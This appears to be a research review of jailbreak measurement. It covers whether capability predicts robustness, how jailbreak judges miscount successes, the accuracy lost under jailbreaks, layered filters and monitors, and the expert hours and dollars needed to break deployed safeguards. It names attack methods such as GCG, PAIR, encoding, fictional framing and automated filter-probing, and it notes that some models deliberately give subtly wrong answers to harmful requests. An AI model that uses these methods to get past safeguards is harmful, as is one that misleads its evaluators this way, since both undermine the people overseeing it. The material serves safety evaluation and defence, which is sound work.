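Xander Davies leads attacks on new models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies said some people had expected smarter models to recognize what an attacker was doing and refuse to help. Davies compared models' robustness in a public attack contest with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, but GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), according to the talk's published summary.

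R² measures how much a fitted line improves on predicting the average for every model:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared errors from the average)

A value of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts robustness no better than the average does. A value of 0.097 means that capability scores account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Using the GPQA score instead of guessing the average multiplies the typical error by √(1 − 0.097), or about 0.95, so a typical error of 10 points would fall to 9.5.

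Another contest gave almost the same result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success rates for 13 models, which is an R² of about 0.096. The two results are so close that they may come from the same data, in which case the second would not be independent confirmation.

Thirteen models are too few to rule out a stronger relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so greater ability could help a lot or hurt modestly. Individual comparisons are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was also the most robust.

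A developer's newer models are not always more robust, however. In *INFUSE* (2026), prompt injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit ended its runs early, so that rate is not evidence of robustness.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, covering more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers first retrained the attackers not to refuse. Attacks usually worked when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and the success rate dropped quickly once the target was more capable. Capability explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable targets were to the best attack, after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that were unusually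 robust.

Both results can be right. Panfilov and colleagues included some very weak targets, and a wider range of ability makes a trend easier to see. Their attackers also had fixed abilities, while people in a contest could learn from each other and change their approach. The four excluded Llama models support Davies's view that effort matters more than ability, since Panfilov and colleagues attribute these models' robustness to heavy safety training.

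### Measuring success against the attacker's effort

An attack success rate doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the first attempt from one that fails on the tenth. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot the success rate against the compute an attacker has used so far. They count the arithmetic operations needed to run the target, the judge and any attacking model, plus those needed to calculate gradients if the attack uses them. They then use the curve to find the average compute per request at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

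Suppose an attacker tries ten harmful requests on two models, with up to ten attempts at each request. Model A complies with six requests on the first attempt and two on the second. Model B complies with two on the sixth attempt, three on the eighth and three on the tenth. Neither model complies with the remaining two. Model B is twice as large, so each attempt on it uses two units of compute instead of one.

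| Attempts allowed | A: success rate | A: average cost per request | B: success rate | B: average cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.4 | 0% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 80% | 2.2 | 20% | 12.0 |
| 8 | 80% | 2.6 | 50% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 80% | 3.0 | 80% | 17.2 |

For instance, with two attempts allowed, six of A's requests take one attempt and the other four take two, so the average is 1.4. Both models end at 80%, but reaching 50% takes 1 unit against A and 15.2 units against B. Half of those 15.2 units come only from B's size. An attacker who pays a fixed price per message would care about the number of attempts instead.

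Measured this way, the benefit of size depends heavily on the attack. GCG needed about 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate against the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights as against the one with 0.5 billion. A simple attack that inserts the request into ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and its final success rate fell only from 99% to 94%. Attackers can choose whichever attack needs less compute, so the 20-fold increase offers little practical protection.

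Safety training also had uneven effects. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to resist harmful requests cut the success rate of PAIR, which uses a model to rewrite requests, from 98% to 75%. But GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in the training data.

These experiments used small attack budgets. GCG ran for only ten steps instead of its usual 500, so a model that stayed below 50% might have failed soon afterward. The researchers also tested only small open models and did not adapt their attacks to each defense. Compute figures leave out the time people spend inventing an attack, which may be the largest part of the effort for someone attacking a well-defended commercial model.

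### Better models also make better attackers

Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacking model's average success rose almost in line with its general ability. They predict that people will find it harder to break future models, but their forecast measures human skill by a score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, which may be a poor measure of skill at persuasion or deception. People can also use AI to help with their attacks.

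Models can already carry out such attacks with little supervision. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions and let them plan and hold conversations with nine targets. The overall success rate was very high. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

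More capable models are also more useful to an attacker who jailbreaks them. A jailbreak often makes a model's answers worse because it distorts the request. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks and found that more capable models lost less accuracy on four of five benchmarks.

### Does ability help, or only investment?

Davies attributes most recent progress to deliberate work by developers, such as extra training and separate filters. The strongest evidence is that AISI's team could break one model in minutes on some harmful topics but needed hours on biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its defenses. The model was equally capable in both cases, so its ability cannot explain the difference.

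Still, more capable models may benefit more from that work. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models improved more with each round of adversarial training and better resisted slightly altered attacks. Longer reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule to apply, which someone has to write. The contests can't separate these effects well, because developers that build more capable models may also spend more on safety.

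Most plausibly, ability makes a deliberate defense more effective but can't replace one. Any advantage also depends on which models the attackers have. With the same limit on queries, Gemini 4 Argon withstood attacks from three weaker Gemini models but not from another copy of itself. A model that resists every attacker available at its release may therefore become easier to break as attackers get better models.

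## Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded

Attack success rates for jailbreaks depend on a judge, the person or program that decides whether each answer gives the harmful help the attacker asked for. A model can agree to a harmful request without giving any such help. For example, it might agree to provide a poison recipe and then write a thriller scene with no chemistry in it, or give a detailed recipe that doesn't work. Souly, Lu and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and real successes.

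If a model agrees to a harmful request but gives no useful content, whether the attack succeeded depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer checking whether the model follows its rules can count any agreement as a failure. Someone estimating how dangerous the model is needs to know whether the instructions it gives would work. For a threatening letter, correctness hardly matters, because the text does harm on its own.

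### How judges go wrong

The judge that takes the least compute is a keyword rule, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts everything else, including nonsense, as a success. It can also miss refusals for trivial reasons. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, used a list of phrases with straight apostrophes, so at least 80 of the 472 responses the rule counted as successes were refusals with curly apostrophes.

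A language model can also judge whether an answer is harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared two kinds of model judge on 596 answers that people had labeled. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models with written instructions were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones. These chat models were small and their instructions were untuned, so stronger models would probably do better.

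Gao then added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. The chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. The classifier almost never reversed its verdicts, but an attack that used its weights to optimize a short added string reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

A rubric breaks the verdict into parts. In StrongREJECT, a model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores

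(convincing + specific − 2) / 8

JADES, a more elaborate rubric, splits the request into weighted questions and scores the answer to each. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. JADES matched the human labels most often, 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other, followed by StrongREJECT. Prompted judges that gave one overall verdict did worse. JADES's developers had created one of the sets, but JADES also ranked first on the other.

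Answers score well on these rubrics if they look useful, whether or not they are correct. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers that models had deliberately made plausible but wrong. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successes and JADES 79.2%, compared with 57.8% for a model giving a single verdict. The judges that agree best with human labels can therefore be among the most likely to accept a convincing error, perhaps because many human labelers can't check the facts either.

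Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues built a judge that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step, and checks the order of the steps. It accepted 42.2% of the answers that were meant to be wrong, though nobody had confirmed that all of them were. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22% to 51% of sampled answers previously counted as successes.

Domain experts can spot wrong steps that other judges miss, but their time is expensive, and they can't safely test a poison recipe. They also make mistakes, as the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* found when they rechecked their own solutions. In Gao's study, the added refusal sentence misled a human reviewer in two of 80 cases.

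### When real successes are rare

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts on a well-defended model and 2% of them really succeed. The judge misses 10% of the successes and wrongly labels 5% of the failures as successes.

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge reports 67 successes in 1,000 attempts, but 49 of them are false. The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. A 5% error rate is close to what JADES achieved in Mu's tests, but it inflates the result this much because failures outnumber successes by 49 to 1. If half the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have reported 47.5%, which is nearly right. A judge that is accurate on models that are easy to attack can therefore greatly overstate the success rate on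 models that resist most attacks.

In general, if t is the true success rate, m is the share of successes the judge misses and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags,

reported rate = (1 − m) × t + f × (1 − t)

A tester who knows m and f can solve this for t. In the example, that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct answer. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. If the tester believed f was 4%, the estimate would be 3.1%, and at 6% it would be 0.8%. Measuring f to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 hand-labeled failures. Having an expert read the 67 flagged answers would be easier, and would remove the 49 false successes and leave only two real successes undetected.

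Repeated attempts make false successes more common because testers often count a request as broken if the judge marks any of several answers as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate the effect for a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. With 50 independent attempts per request, it would count 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39.5%, of the requests as broken even if every attempt failed.

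Real data can be as bad as the example. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages the other way around, apparently by mistake.) In one comparison, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false successes.

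Schwinn and colleagues also tried four other judges on a sample of these answers, half of them harmful. The judges were only slightly more accurate than chance, and sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. The sample left out the easy refusals that the first classifier had screened out, so the judges would do better on an ordinary mix of answers. The labelers rated whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so the number of useful answers may be lower still.

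### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same thing. It discusses an earlier paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. That paper's attack had 392 chances per request, while GCG had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

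Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer passed their judge. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had scored 88%, with a somewhat different judge. Some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

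Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose attacks on each system succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 90% of successes on the first system and wrongly flags 30% of failures, it reports a success rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of successes on the second and wrongly flags 16% of failures, it reports 46%.

Two studies from late 2026 measured how much these choices matter. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models using 50 harmful requests and judged the results in three ways. The table shows success rates averaged across the models.

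| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 answers selected for one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest, since the classifier rejected every fictional story while the rubric accepted more than a third.

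The ranking also changed with the number of attempts. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fictional story by 64% to 32%. When the researchers limited both attacks to five answers per request, the story won by 66% to 16%. The limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not be the only cause of the reversal.

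Niloy and Rahaman tested seven open models with 250 prompts each, covering five kinds of attack. They judged the answers with the keyword rule, which also treated very short answers as refusals, and with Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which could label an answer as harmful or partially harmful.

| Model | Keyword rule | Harmful or partially harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
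| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks as the least robust model under the keyword rule, the second most robust if partial help counts as a success, and the most robust if only fully harmful answers count. The apostrophe error explains part of this reversal, because it accounts for at least 49 of the model's 102 keyword successes. Without those, the attack success rate would be about 21%, in the middle of the group.

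The last column is also a weak basis for a ranking. Apart from Mistral, each model gave between one and seven fully harmful answers, so changing a few verdicts could reorder them. Phi-4 judged its own answers as well as the other models', and nobody had properly checked its verdicts against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did.

### Are jailbroken answers worse?

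Jailbreaks can cost a model accuracy, but the loss is hard to measure on bomb instructions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers:

1. Measure how often a model answers math or biology questions correctly.
2. Train or instruct the model to refuse questions on that subject.
3. Jailbreak the model and measure its accuracy on the questions it now answers.

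The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems. PAIR, an attack that uses a model to rewrite requests, reduced accuracy by up to 91% relative to the original, which would leave about 8% of the problems solved correctly. Adding an instruction to answer math questions restored the model's full accuracy, so making it refuse these questions had not damaged its ability to solve them. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance also reduced accuracy only slightly. The loss of accuracy was no smaller for larger Llama models or easier problems.

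*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by researchers at Anthropic, reports that jailbreaks reduce performance less as models become more capable. On five sets of multiple-choice biology questions, jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Opus lost only about 2% under the strongest attack on deployed filters known at the time.

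Differences between the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. In the Anthropic study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and weaker models often could not decode it. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. They tested only Claude models, so the trend may not hold for other models.

Most importantly for safety, both studies found attacks that barely reduced the model's performance. An attacker can choose one of these if it also gets past the safeguards, so a developer can't rely on jailbreaks to worsen the model's answers. Jailbreaks may still worsen longer work. The Anthropic researchers found larger losses on questions that need more reasoning, and an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent.

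#### From harmless questions to dangerous ones

Both studies assume that a jailbreak damages answers about weapons roughly as much as answers to harmless questions. This is reasonable if the damage comes from garbling the request, since an encoded request is equally hard to read whatever its subject. The assumption may fail if the model treats dangerous subjects differently, because it could then have a reason to get a weapons question wrong that it doesn't have for a math problem. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong on purpose.

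Nikolić and colleagues partly addressed this by rewriting math problems to be about bombs and other dangerous subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Jailbreaks got it to answer, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions. This shows that jailbreaks can also reduce accuracy when they bypass a model's real safety training, although the model still only had to do arithmetic.

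Multiple-choice tests may also understate how much a loss of accuracy matters in a long procedure. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole procedure is right 82% of the time. At 97% per step, this falls to 54%. But an attacker who notices a failed step can ask again, so a wrong answer might cause only a delay.

### When the model knows more than its judge

An attack looks more dangerous than it is when a judge who knows less than the model accepts a wrong answer because it sounds expert. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models are better at writing deliberately wrong answers, so judges may make this error more often as models improve.

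A judge that rejects correct answers because they look odd undercounts successful attacks. If it relies on web searches, it is likely to reject a correct step that nobody has published, although new information may help an attacker most. A tester could also mistake a model's deliberate errors for ignorance and conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

Jailbreak results are harder to interpret than results from games. If an adversary wins a large share of its games against KataGo, the best possible adversary must win at least about as large a share. A reported jailbreak rate doesn't provide this kind of lower bound unless someone has confirmed that the attacks succeeded. Consistency checks help only a little, because they can show that two answers conflict but not which one is wrong.

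Nikolić and colleagues suggest testing dangerous abilities in fields where people can check the results reliably, such as cybersecurity. A tester can run an attack program on an isolated computer and see whether it breaks in, even without understanding how it works. They also ask developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, who could then compare a jailbroken model with an unrestricted one on the same harmful task and measure how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability.

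## Safeguards on deployed models, measured in expert hours and dollars

Most people use a leading language model through its developer's servers, so the developer can check every message and every answer. These checks, the model's training, and the monitoring of accounts are the model's safeguards. Testers have measured the strength of these safeguards by the hours experts need to get past them, the money an attacker would have to spend, and the chance that a single attempt works.

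The first two measures usually concern a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. Someone building a weapon would need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that worked once by luck would not be enough.

### How the layers work together

A request for help with a weapon may have to get past several layers:

1. An input filter, usually a separate and smaller model, reads the request and can block it.
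2. The main model, which has learned to refuse such requests, decides whether to help.
3. A monitor reads the model's private reasoning or its activations for signs that it is about to help.
4. An output filter reads the answer and can stop it before the user sees it all.
5. Account monitoring looks for patterns across a user's conversations and can lead to a ban.

Several imperfect layers can form a strong defense if they fail in different cases. Suppose a disguised request gets past the input filter 20% of the time, past the model's training 10% of the time and past the output filter 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2% of the time, or once in 500 attempts. If the same disguises get past all three layers, the attack could succeed as often as 10% of the time.

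Monitors that read a model's activations need little extra computation because the model has already produced them. But they rely on the same internal signals as the model's own decision to refuse, so one attack may defeat both. Adam Gleave, who worked on the attacks on robots and KataGo and now runs FAR.AI, discusses this problem in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

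Gleave also considers account bans weak for now, because resellers make it cheap to get a new account. Anthropic doesn't let people in China open accounts, yet everyone Gleave knows there has one. Gleave suggests a minimum deposit, which would make each ban cost the attacker money without requiring proof of identity.

Every layer also blocks some harmless requests. AI developers can leave a wide margin by blocking anything close to a dangerous subject, but users notice when this affects harmless requests. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated the question as biology and switched to a less capable model. Wide margins are even harder to use in computer security, because malicious programs can look much like ordinary system software and AI developers earn much of their revenue from programmers.

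### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's filters

The best-known test measured in expert hours was of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues introduced in early 2025. These classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs. The "constitution" is a list of the kinds of content to allow and block. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the filters on these examples. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

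Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty program. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation.

A revised version increased the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack this version in an online demonstration with eight levels. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarizes the result as one fully successful human-led attack in more than 3,700 hours.

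One success gives only a rough idea of the effort required. If every hour had the same chance of producing a break, the average time to a break could be anywhere from about 660 hours to more than 100,000. But an open contest attracts many beginners, whose hours are less likely to produce one, so an expert team might need far fewer hours than the total suggests.

In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described a later version. Its filter reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A light check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and Cunningham and colleagues report strong protection against universal jailbreaks.

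A safeguard's record against human attackers can become outdated when someone automates the search for jailbreaks. In 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a program that develops universal jailbreaks using only information about whether the filter blocks each input. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The program also got past the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from human-written attacks.

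The program sets off the filter many times before it succeeds. If the filter checks each message separately, every refusal gives the attacker a little information. Account monitoring might detect the long run of blocked attempts, which is a good reason to keep it despite its weaknesses, though an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI also times how long its own experts take to break a model's safeguards. Davies said that by December 2025 the team had broken every system it had tried. One model took about 10 minutes, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

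The comparison is rough, as Davies acknowledges. Against the first model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone spent inventing it. Part of the 40-fold increase may therefore show only that the old attack had stopped working, which is still useful protection against people who can copy an attack but not design one. But Davies's team had probably become more skilled in the meantime, in which case the increase understates how much the safeguards had improved.

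Times also varied between the latest models from different developers, from about 30 minutes to five hours according to Davies. For one model, the team needed about five hours on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, so a single number for a model can be misleading. According to the talk's published summary, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can leave out the filters or retrain the model.

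The newest estimates are higher for the best-defended systems. A determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to the 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model. These figures suggest that the improvement continued, but they are rough estimates from a different team, so they don't show that the time rose from seven hours to several weeks.

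### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to make such comparisons more systematic by running the same attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers included Kellin Pelrine, who had learned to beat KataGo by hand.

The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, and others add to it, disguise it or follow up on the model's answer. Few work alone, so the researchers combined them. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500.

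The 360 harmful requests, called attacker goals, cover five areas with 72 goals each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions with little legitimate use, and two specialists reviewed each of these. The other half state a harmful purpose more openly.

Running every attack on every goal would have been too expensive, so each attack went through three rounds in each area:

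1. Try it on 8 goals, and drop it if it succeeds on fewer than 4.
2. Try it on 24 other goals, and drop it if it succeeds on fewer than half.
3. Try it on all 72, and call it universal in that area if it succeeds on at least 75%.

The short first round loses few good attacks. One that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing it.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak found at random |
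|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

When an expert chose the attacks, the share that worked against the two weaker models rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model, so a specialist who did might succeed more often.

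#### Three ways to calculate the cost

The dollar figures in the table are simply the amount spent testing a model at random divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first and confirm that it is reliable. They imagine an attacker who tries each attack on 8 requests, drops the weak ones, and tests the rest on 103 requests. The estimate is roughly

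cost = price per attempt × average attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works × a correction for near-duplicates

Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of attacks pass the first check, and 1 in 50 of all attacks is universal. The average attack then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or 35 cents. Finding a universal one takes 50 attacks on average, or $17.50. A correction of 1.5 for near-duplicates would raise the estimate to about $26. With the same correction, an attacker who skipped the first check and tried each attack on all 103 requests would spend about $155.

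The correction assumes that a model is less exposed if ten variants of one attack work against it than if ten unrelated attacks do. This is sensible if the attacker has a different collection of attacks. But it seems to underestimate the chances of an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own collection, because that attacker would find a working attack just as quickly whether or not it resembles the others.

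By this method, Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 to break, depending on the area, and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. The widely repeated figure of "under $300" for both models is therefore the simple average, which doesn't include the attacker's cost of confirming the result. Without the first check, the cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

The choice of method changes which area looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber at $24, making cyber its weakest area by the simple average. In the more detailed estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok broke, possibly because many of the successful cyber attacks were close variants of each other.

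The announcement also overstates the result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every area tested. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one area, and none was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology.

The tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced no successes, so the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues instead use the highest success rate reasonably consistent with that result. This rate would produce an average of three successes in a test of that size, with about a 5% chance of seeing none (e<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.05). The resulting cost is $14,200.

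This figure is a lower bound on the estimated average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. It is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every area, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, because the researchers found no universal jailbreaks in any of these cases. The figure therefore reflects how many attacks they tried more than how strong each model is. If they had tried twice as many and still found nothing, it would have been about twice as high.

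These figures exclude the time needed to build FAR.AI's software. They are best used to compare models, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

#### How the judge affects the count

Three automated evaluators scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content it contained, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three. FAR.AI's staff then labeled 600 answers by hand. After a second look at every disagreement, the automated verdict matched the human one 89% of the time. The evaluators wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

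False successes were rare, so the many jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro probably produced detailed, relevant answers. The staff weren't specialists, though, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

The missed successes matter because an attack has to score at least 75% to count as universal. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack that works 90% of the time will score about 69%, and the researchers will discard it. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes in the labeled sample. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every request would score only 67% on average.

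The judge could therefore account for part of the apparent strength in biology. It can't account for all of it, because the same procedure found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3. The answers the judge missed may also come mostly from weak attacks that produce borderline help. Still, the finding of no universal jailbreaks in biology is less certain than it looks.

The hand-labeled sample can't provide a miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the final labels counted none of their answers as a real success. The sample included 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The staff had at first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as jailbroken, against the automated verdict, but reviewers who saw neither verdict reversed all five labels.

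### What it means that two models held

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 attacks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works by the judge's scoring, it is unlikely that more than about 0.3% of all combinations would. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is still 300,000, and an expert doesn't search at random.

A more serious limit is that every attack was static, with even the follow-up messages fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that learn from a model's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the AISI attack that beat Anthropic's filters. They did so because these methods take too many queries to run on every goal, although they note that such methods work best against the most robust models. Nasr and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini resisted a fixed attack every time but still often fell to an adaptive search.

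The researchers also tested only ordinary conversations, not agents that use tools over many steps. They first ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, which probably gave the attacks a slightly better chance. They would have raised the effort only for attacks that passed the first round.

FAR.AI accordingly presents the test as a minimum, and a better attack may still defeat a model that passes. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily found combination of these static techniques can reliably get operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers already use the necessary defenses and have described them publicly, so a model that fails the standard is less secure than its developer could have made it.

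The pattern of failures also suggests that developers choose where to invest. Grok 4.5 eliminated the biological jailbreaks found against Grok 4.3 but had at least as many jailbreaks as before in the other four areas. Gleave explains that developers' early voluntary commitments focused on biology, and that safeguards take about a year to refine. Dangerous questions are also easier to tell from ordinary ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge concerns manufacturing and has industrial uses. The uneven results fit Davies's view that robustness depends more on effort than on general capability.

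### How often one attempt works

The security company Gray Swan instead reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan sells security testing to AI developers, so it benefits when these results worry them. It keeps the test questions private to stop developers from training on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

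The table shows three models from November 2026. The last column is a calculation from the chemical rate, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model | Chemical misuse: breaks per attempt | Biological misuse: breaks per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of one chemical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | About 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | About 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | About 12 |

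Making 50 attempts takes a determined person little work and a program almost none, so even a rate of 1.4% gives limited protection. The assumption that attempts are independent is crude. An attack that has failed once may keep failing when repeated, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the table's figures.

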